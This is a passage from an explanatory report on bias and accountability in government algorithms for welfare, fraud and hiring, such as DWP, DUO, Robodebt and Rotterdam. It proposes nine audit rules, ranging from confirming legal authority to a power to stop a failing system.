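| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
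|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers the result good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. By that standard the model did well on couples and people with an illness, and less well on older claimants and foreign nationals. DWP decided to retrain the model but keep using it, and saw only "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

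The standard is weak. For couples, both ratios are below 1, but referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as referrals of single claimants. DWP published only the ratios, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 single claimants and half of those referrals are correct, so 50 are wrong. It would then refer 83 of every 1,000 couples, and only 12% of those referrals would be correct, so 73 would be wrong. Couples would be wrongly referred at a higher rate than single claimants whenever more than about a fifth of the referrals of single claimants were correct.

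The comparison for foreign nationals doesn't depend on that assumption. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be correct, so the model must have wrongly referred non-UK nationals at least 2.2 times as often, relative to their number. Amsterdam was worried by a ratio of 1.3 on the same measure, the false positive share. DWP could fairly answer that its wrong referrals do less harm, since they typically delay an advance by one day and don't involve a home visit. But the one-day figure covers only people whose advances staff approved, and if staff wrongly refuse an honest person, DWP counts the refusal as a success for the model.

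DWP couldn't test for bias by ethnicity, sex or disability because too few of the people referred by the model had answered its equality questions. Claimants can choose whether to answer, and DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the group in question has given them. The only protected characteristic it tested was age, which it could work out from dates of birth. It also tested nationality, which it said was not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act defines race to include nationality.

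Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP might have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and might be using this to excuse itself from its legal duties. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes the submission and reports that the anti-fraud model directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Staff refused about 7,000 of the requests it referred. DWP didn't say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost, which makes it harder to judge whether they justify the disparities.

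Amnesty International is right that missing data can't show that a model is fair, but "untestable" is too strong. DWP could make the equality questions compulsory, though that would demand still more from claimants. It could also ask a statistics office to match its records with census answers and return only totals, much as DUO did. The 70% rule protects against drawing conclusions from an unrepresentative minority, but DWP should still look for better data.

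In August 2026 another public body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), took a more favourable view of the model. The IMA protects the rights that European citizens in Britain kept after Brexit. Its paper *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information shown to it by DWP assured it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that the citizens it protects were at no greater risk of disadvantage, and took no further action.

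Leaving nationality out of the inputs doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Ethnicity wasn't an input at DUO either, and DWP's assessment found that the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. The IMA may still be right about the people in its remit, because DWP's figures don't separate Europeans from other foreign nationals. Outsiders can't check this because the evidence is classified.

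The AI model that DWP is testing for Targeted Case Review could affect people more seriously, because claimants under review risk having their payments suspended. IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that researchers had warned the model could disadvantage some claimants. In an October 2026 answer to an MP, published by UK Parliament, DWP gave no rates by protected characteristic.

### Following people past the score

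A test of a model's scores can miss discrimination by the staff who use them. At DUO, students with a non-European background were twice as likely to get a high-risk score, but staff selected them for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students, according to Erasmus Magazine. Even among students whom the profile rated low risk, those with a non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to get a visit. Staff looked at social media and at who else lived at the address. Statistics Netherlands cautioned that the difference didn't prove prejudice, because instructions such as leaving out student housing could also produce it. Replacing the profile with random selection would not have been enough to remove the difference if staff had kept choosing whom to visit in the same way.

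Later stages can also hide a disparity. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds candidates for employers' vacancies. Its analysts turn a vacancy into search terms, run them on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022 and examined seven stages, from receiving the vacancy to handing over the shortlist.

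Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. An auditor who compared only these totals would have found nothing wrong. The shortlists look different when divided by the type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
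| €15,000 to €24,000 a year | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 a year | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The analysts' shortlists fell below it for full-time jobs and for jobs in the middle salary band. In the lowest salary band, women and men did about equally well. The data also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts may have filtered them out by age, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

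The audit can't establish who caused the disparities. TalentClue didn't reveal how its search ranks people, even to the agency, and analysts kept no record of their search terms or of why they rejected anyone. The data lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, which might explain some of the gap, and 24% of records had no gender listed. The last stage is the least certain, because the agency doesn't systematically find out what employers decide after receiving a shortlist. The dataset includes some hires, but it can't show whether employers corrected the imbalance in the shortlists or added to it.

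An audit's result can also depend on when it is done. In 2017 the analysts shortlisted men more often than women by 6.5 percentage points, and by 2022 the gap was 1.3 points. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which would have narrowed the gap in points even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas carries out such audits, argues for continuous monitoring in addition to periodic checks. The firm has a commercial interest in that advice, but Amsterdam's experience supports it, since the city's model passed its test on old applications and failed in use the following summer.

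## Audit rules that would move the burden

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias and to shelve it when the pilot went badly. A less willing operator could have skipped both steps. Inquiries, regulators and researchers have therefore proposed rules that would make an *audit* harder to avoid. An audit is a check of a system against a stated standard, done by someone who doesn't run the system day to day. The nine rules below would shift some of the burden of proof from the people being monitored to the operators.

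### 1. Confirm legal authority before automating

Under this rule, an auditor checks which provision of the law allows each step of the calculation and whether the software does what the lawyers approved. An auditor of Australia's Robodebt scheme would have compared its method, dividing yearly income by 26, with a law that required actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers raised the problem in 2014, but the scheme went ahead.

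Auditors need to repeat the check when the law changes. In 2022 Australia let officials decide whether to cancel the benefits of jobseekers who kept missing their obligations, but the software went on cancelling them automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2025 that 964 people had lost payments this way.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a single legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, people would have a clear way to seek review, and independent experts could examine the business rules. The commission also wanted a body with power to audit these systems. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025.

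From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Under that duty, the department would have had to tell people that a computer used their tax records, but not show them the formula. Publishing the business rules would have been more useful, because any benefits lawyer could then have compared the averaging with the law.

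Legal advice costs very little compared with a settlement of up to A$475 million, but a legal check only catches practices that courts would rule unlawful. For years, the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes upheld the rule that made parents repay the full benefit over a small mistake, so an auditor who checked only legality would have passed it.

### 2. Write down why this group and not another

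Before monitoring begins, the operator would have to record whom it plans to watch, what evidence points to them, and why it isn't watching others who cause similar losses. The auditor would then test those reasons. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, describes one such test from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The auditor asks whether the criteria separate people by race or nationality, directly or through a proxy. Selecting people directly by race is always forbidden. An indirect distinction needs a justification, and DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had none for its student grant profile.

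A draft Dutch technical standard, published for consultation in March 2026, would also require agencies to discuss with the people affected whether a profile is needed. Its drafters couldn't agree about proxies for race. The majority thought an agency could in theory justify using one, but Amnesty International and two other campaign groups replied that no such justification exists in practice when governments profile people for risk.

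A written reason would have exposed the Dutch tax authority's assumption that parents with the largest benefits were the most likely to commit fraud. The authority called this principle "high benefit, high risk". The largest benefits went to the poorest families, and although it makes some sense to look where the most money is at stake, the size of a payment doesn't indicate whether a parent is honest.

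The State Commission also points out that each agency judges its own profile, so nobody assesses the profiles together. Suppose five agencies each check 5% of people a year, but 10% of one minority, independently of one another. About 12 in 10,000 people in general will face three or more checks in a year, compared with 86 in 10,000 in the minority. Doubling the rate at each agency therefore raises the risk of repeated checks about sevenfold. For this reason, the commission wants a central supervisor to test profiles in advance and assess their combined effect.

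Giving a written reason takes little work, but an agency can write a plausible one for almost anything. The requirement to give reasons is more useful if the agency also has to show results.

### 3. Keep a random sample as a baseline

One audit rule would require an office to choose some people at random and check them the same way it checks those its model selects. An office that checks only the people its model selects can't tell whether the model does better than random selection. The committee that studied Rotterdam's model recommended such checks.

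The sample can be fairly small:

**margin of error ≈ 2 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of checks)**

With 400 random checks and Rotterdam's violation rate of 21%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish random selection from the rate of roughly 31.5% that the city's model seems to have achieved. About 316 of the people checked would have broken no rule, so the office should make the check as light as it can.

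The State Commission would go much further and replace profiling with random checks or checks on everyone. It argues that models learn from records of past unequal treatment, that people seldom know an agency has profiled them, and that agencies often can't show that profiling works. Its final report in June, *Discriminatie doorbreken* (2026), repeated its call to stop current and planned profiling. The commission says that if the government continues anyway, it must first show that a profile is necessary and proportionate and doesn't discriminate. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards exist, which is milder than the report's recommendation.

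### Does random checking find as much?

The commission's report says only that the advantage of profiling is often unproven. Commission member Sennay Ghebreab went further in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, saying that research shows random sampling is "just as effective, if not more effective". The interview doesn't name the research, but the report cites an article with a similar result, by the scientist William Press, on ethnic profiling and the search for terrorists.

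Suppose one of 100 travellers is an offender. Ten of them look risky, and each has a 5% chance of being the offender. The other 90 share the remaining 50%. Guards pick one traveller at a time and don't remember whom they have already checked. The average number of checks before they find the offender is:

**expected checks = sum, over all travellers, of (chance of being the offender ÷ chance of being picked each time)**

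If the guards pick people purely at random, they need 100 checks. If they pick people in proportion to their risk, every term in the sum equals 1, so they still need 100. They gain nothing because they keep stopping the same innocent people. They do best by picking in proportion to the square root of the risk, which takes 80 checks.

A benefits office, however, keeps records of whom it has checked. If it checks people in order of risk, highest first, and never checks anyone twice, it finds the offender after 30.5 checks on average, compared with 50.5 in random order. So the result for airport guards doesn't apply to such an office, provided its risk estimates are right.

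*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country that tries to predict which children will enter a programme separating them from their families. This happens to about 3 in every 1,000 children. The model raises an alert for the riskiest 5% and catches 73% of the cases. Among 100,000 children, its 5,000 alerts would include 219 of the 300 who are later separated, compared with 15 if the 5,000 were chosen at random.

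DWP's advances model is about three times as effective as random selection, while its Targeted Case Reviews may do no better than chance. Ghebreab's claim is therefore wrong in general, though it may hold for some systems, and only a comparison with random selection can show which ones.

Finding more violations is only one of the things that matter. The next table is based on the Rotterdam figures for 30,000 recipients and on the assumption that the model is twice as likely to flag members of one group, who make up a fifth of the recipients who broke no rule.

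| | Random | Model, same number of checks | Model, same number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 667 |
| Violations found | 210 | 315 | 210 |
| People checked who broke no rule | 790 | 685 | 457 |
| Their risk of a check, disfavoured group | 3.3% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Their risk of a check, everyone else | 3.3% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

If the city makes the same number of checks either way, switching to random selection means fewer checks for the disfavoured group and more for everyone else. If the city instead uses the model to make fewer checks, even the disfavoured group is slightly better off than under random selection. This is a serious argument against a complete ban, but it depends on the city actually making fewer checks. Amsterdam had hoped to do so, but its pilot produced more investigations. The law may also forbid the unequal treatment even where it leaves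 nobody worse off.

Targeting could also change how people behave, a theoretical possibility that the State Commission raises. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, with 100 rule-breakers in the first and 50 in the second. An office that makes 100 random checks in each group finds 15 violations in total. It then moves all 200 checks to the first group, where the number of rule-breakers falls to 90. The second group notices that it is no longer checked, and rule-breaking there rises to 80 people. The office now finds 18 violations and can report success, although the total number of rule-breakers has risen from 150 to 170.

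Critics think the commission sees discrimination too readily. The Wynia's Week column *Voortdurend de racismekaart trekken kan heel racistisch zijn* calls general criticism of statistical selection nonsense and argues that immigrants can have worse outcomes for reasons other than discrimination. That is true, but in the childcare scandal officials used nationality where it had no value as evidence.

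Checking everyone removes the need to choose whom to check, and is practical where an office can compare records automatically. But if the comparison is faulty, it exposes everyone to the error. Robodebt caused so many false debts partly because the department stopped limiting its checks to the most suspicious files.

### 4. Prove the case before taking the money

To apply this rule, an auditor samples suspensions and debts and checks what evidence the agency held on the day it acted. A data match is a reason to ask questions, but to stop a payment or demand money back, the agency would need evidence of what it alleges, such as the person's actual earnings or absence. The Australian Senate committee that examined Robodebt in 2017 recommended that the department take back full responsibility for calculating debts, using people's real fortnightly earnings.

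Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American officials have had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. The Supreme Court reasoned that someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they appeal, and it accepted that some ineligible people would be paid in the meantime. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court ruled that officials could stop disability benefits without a hearing first, after weighing the recipient's interest, the government's costs and how far an earlier hearing would reduce mistakes.

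The British child benefit checks allow a rough estimate of those costs. HMRC stopped payments immediately and eventually found about 9,300 families ineligible. If each had two children, paying these families for one more month while HMRC asked questions would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million it expected to save. HMRC could then have tried to recover the money. About 14,400 eligible families would have kept their child benefit while they answered.

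Organised fraud, such as a hundred claims paid into one bank account, should be an exception because the money may be gone within days. The agency could then suspend payment first, as long as it has specific evidence and someone independent reviews the decision quickly.

### 5. Report errors by group and by harm

The operator would publish how often it wrongly flags people in each group, and what happened to them. Most fairness tests measure only how often people are wrongly flagged. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people in each of two equally large groups. Those in the first group wait a week for their money and those in the second wait eight, perhaps because more of them need an interpreter. The false positive shares are identical, but people in the first group go without a combined 100 weeks of payments, and those in the second go without 800.

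In its July letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), the Dutch home affairs ministry says it is working out how to make one such test, a scan for unequal selection, available to the whole government. The scan comes from the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, the government's economic forecaster. The ministry says it will report on progress in early 2027.

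This rule is needed even when a model leaves out a sensitive characteristic. The designers of the Latin American child-welfare model excluded indigenous status, yet indigenous children were about 1.3 times as likely as others to get a high-risk prediction. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose organisation audited the model, recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

That means collecting more sensitive data, which is the main drawback. A study at Eindhoven University of Technology for the Institute for Human Rights concluded in March 2026 that quantitative methods alone can't establish discrimination, because the legal test also depends on whether the operator had a good reason.

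### 6. Search equally hard for underpayments

An office that counts only the overpayments it finds has no reason to look for people it owes. Under this rule, the auditor would compare the staff hours spent looking for overpayments and underpayments, compare the money found in each, and check whether staff get credit for correcting an underpayment. Britain's Public Accounts Committee has pressed the Department for Work and Pensions to pay more attention to underpayments.

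DWP has shown that such a search is possible. In 2021 the National Audit Office reported an estimate that DWP had underpaid 134,000 pensioners, many of them married women and widows, by more than £1 billion. DWP went through its records, so the pensioners didn't have to discover the mistakes themselves, and had paid out more than £700 million by late 2024.

Under a rule requiring an equal search for underpayments and overpayments, an agency could still divide its spending in proportion to the money involved. In 2025-26 claimants missed out on £4.9 billion through DWP's errors and their own unreported changes, while £9.9 billion was overpaid. On that basis, about a third of the effort would go to finding people who could be getting more. The rule would give people who receive a letter about a review some reason to hope for a higher payment. It would also raise benefit spending, which helps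 to explain why finance ministries find it less attractive than fraud checks.

### 7. Tell people they were flagged, and why

The simplest way to audit a notice is to give it to someone who doesn't know the case and ask what the agency thinks is wrong, which records it used, and what would settle the matter. Dutch parents whose evidence the tax authority rejected couldn't have answered the last question. Many people could have spotted the mistake in their Robodebt letter if it had shown the calculation, with the same income in all 26 fortnights.

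The Institute for Human Rights has asked for a legal duty to disclose and explain any profile or algorithm behind a decision that directly affects someone. A proposal that Carolus Grütters sent to the State Commission in December 2025 would apply at an earlier stage, by making the choice of whom to check a legal "selection decision" with its own safeguards. Agencies would have to select at random unless they could show that this was impossible and that their own method didn't discriminate. People who are investigated and then cleared might then be able to challenge their selection, which a right tied to the final decision doesn't let them do.

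Adding a sentence to a standard letter costs almost nothing. Even an agency that has to withhold an exact threshold can tell most people that their bank balance doesn't match their claim.

### 8. Give auditors the data and the right to publish

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes audits by an organisation's own staff from audits by outsiders. Internal audits can find problems early, but organisations rarely share the results, and the public doesn't regard these audits as independent. External auditors need the datasets, models, documentation and system logs, and may need to interview staff. An external audit that begins after launch may find a harm only once it has spread.

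Access does not help if the operator can suppress the findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited the child-welfare model in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry that ran it, prompted by the international institution that had funded it. The model scored 3.9 million children every month using 280 variables. Eticas found that its developers had tried five possible targets and chosen separation from the family because it was the easiest to predict. Many children suffer serious harm without ever being separated, so the model identified children who resembled the agency's past cases.

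The published accuracy measure, 0.94, described how well the model ranked children overall, but a caseworker could easily misread it as "94% accurate". At the threshold that triggered alerts, the model missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data contained none. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, so the auditors called the model a poverty detector.

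Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Six years later, Eticas assumes that the system is still running and can't say whether anyone acted on its advice. It still doesn't name the country, so outsiders can't check the model or the audit. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia, Eticas counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years, compared with 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. It wants the development banks and foundations that pay for such systems to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Eticas sells evaluations and would benefit from that, but funders have the most influence before the money is spent, and they can insist on publication then.

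Operators can also keep auditors out. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links residents' records in the Indian state of Telangana, but it was refused access and could publish only its method and human rights findings. In Buenos Aires, technical experts examined the city's face recognition system by court order in 2022. They documented searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the city's list of fugitives, although the law restricted the system to people on that list.

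Even an auditor with a legal right to information can be deceived, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman was over Robodebt. Auditors are harder to mislead if they can search an agency's files directly instead of relying on officials to choose the documents. The Royal Commission recommended that department heads be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and the Australian government included such a requirement in a 2025 bill.

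### Audits that operators can avoid

Many audit rules let the operator decide whether they apply. As of March 2026, Dutch public bodies had classed only 38 of their 1,392 registered algorithms as high-risk. According to the State Commission, the Dutch data protection authority warned that agencies were misclassifying algorithms to escape transparency rules. In 2024, the national audit office pointed out that an agency has an incentive to rate its own system's risk as minimal because fewer requirements then apply.

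The State Commission developed a discrimination test to help public bodies examine their own services. A team of four to six employees works through it with a coach in four sessions over two to four months and draws up a plan of action. Customs, the city of Arnhem and the student finance agency DUO tried it first. MPs wanted all public service providers to use it, but in May 2026 the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, refused to make it compulsory.

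In *Beleidsreactie tweede voortgangsrapportage discriminatie in dienstverlening* (2026), Heerma gave parliament three reasons for keeping the discrimination test voluntary: the test is new and the government wants more experience with it, staff may learn less if it becomes a formality, and some organisations already have their own tools. According to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026), about 40 bodies had used the test in six months, and the ministry will spend more than €4.3 million between 2026 and 2030 encouraging others to use it.

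The second reason has some force, because people can easily fill in a form without thinking. But the organisations that volunteer are probably those already worried about discrimination, and the tax authority of 2013 might not have been among them. Employees also examine their own organisation, so the test is not strictly an audit. The team discusses how to share its report with managers but has no duty to publish it. Making the test compulsory would help less than sending in an outside auditor.

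MPs debated the subject again in June. One motion, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026), called for public bodies to take the tests periodically. Beckerman's *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026) asked the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling. In July the ministry said it would respond to the recommendations together with the commission's final report, but couldn't yet say when. It expects to publish a draft law extending the equal treatment act to government decisions in the first half of 2027. The act currently covers decisions such as selecting someone for a check only where they involve race and social security.

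Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of software that helps them choose whom to hire or promote. The audit compares how often the software selects or favours people of different sexes and races. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

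The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. A rejected applicant or other outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has ignored the law.

Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, but people had little chance of knowing that an employer had used software to assess them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, which may be less than an audit costs. A public list of every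 employer's answer, including "we use no such tool", would at least let people check those answers.

### 9. Let a bad result stop the system

An employer in New York can publish an audit showing a large racial gap and keep using the software, because the hiring law requires an audit but sets no pass mark. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to bring a case. A stopping rule sets the limits in advance. It might require the operator to switch off a system that has no legal basis, does no better than the random sample, or has a false positive rate for one group above a set multiple of another's.

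The Dutch probation service shows what can happen without such a rule. It used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. The State Commission reports that the service received warnings of possible discrimination in 2020, but that these led to no concrete measures. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported software errors, badly outdated data and proxies for migrant background, and concluded that anti-discrimination law prohibited the algorithm. The service stopped using it immediately. At the usual rate, it would have used OxRec more than 200,000 times since the first warnings.

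Some operators are starting to have their systems tested before launch. DUO is building a new system to detect misuse of student grants, and *State Commission*, an article on the Dutch university news site Cursor, reports that the education minister has promised an independent review before the system is used. Amsterdam's pilot showed that a review before launch can't replace later ones.

Stopping a system means losing what it would have found. For DWP's advances model, which saved less than £5 million directly in three years, a three-month pause would cost about £400,000 at most. Pausing Targeted Case Review for the same time would lose about £48 million in savings, based on its first three years, although DWP would also spend less on staff. Because a pause can lose this much money, a small gap between groups that could be due to chance should lead to a larger sample, and the system should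 stop only if the gap persists. A random or manual process also needs to be ready, or officials will say they can't do without the model.

A rule that halts the software must also cover the decisions it has already made. If the agency turns off the software but keeps collecting the debts it produced, people who were wrongly billed still have to pay.

### Which rules would have caught the three failures

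No single rule would have been enough for all three systems. Testing errors by group is the most popular remedy, but on its own it would have missed Robodebt's central fault. Suppose the department had billed 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 300 of the debts in each group were false. The scheme would have passed because the error rates were equal, even though averaging income gave the department no lawful basis for any of the 2,000 debts. An audit also needed to check whether the law allowed debts to be calculated this way.

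The table gives a judgement of what each rule would have revealed or prevented if an honest auditor had applied it from the start.

| Rule | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal authority | Partly: use of nationality, but not full repayment, which the courts upheld | Yes: averaging was unlawful | Partly: language as a proxy for origin |
| 2. Written reason | Yes: nationality was no reason to doubt a nursery contract | Unlikely: a data mismatch looked like a good reason | Yes: many intimate variables had no clear purpose |
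| 3. Random baseline | Partly: biased selection, but not the harsh rules | Yes, if staff checked real payslips | Yes: the model was only modestly better than chance |
| 4. Proof first | Partly: immediate suspensions, but a missing signature still counted as proof | Yes: most false debts would never have gone out | Partly: suspensions during checks |
| 5. Errors by group and harm | Yes: foreign parents, and huge debts for small mistakes | No by group; perhaps by harm | Yes, if the city had measured who was wrongly flagged |
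| 6. Underpayments | No, though it would have weakened the motive to reclaim money | No, for the same reason | No |
| 7. Notice and reasons | Yes: parents would have known what was missing | Yes, if letters had shown the sum | Partly: staff couldn't explain a score from 500 trees |
| 8. Independent auditors | Yes, with access to the model and files | Yes, with direct access to the legal advice | Yes: the city's audit office did find serious faults |
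| 9. Power to stop | Yes: from the Ombudsman's 2017 report at the latest | Yes: once tribunals kept rejecting averaging | Yes: sooner than the city stopped by itself |
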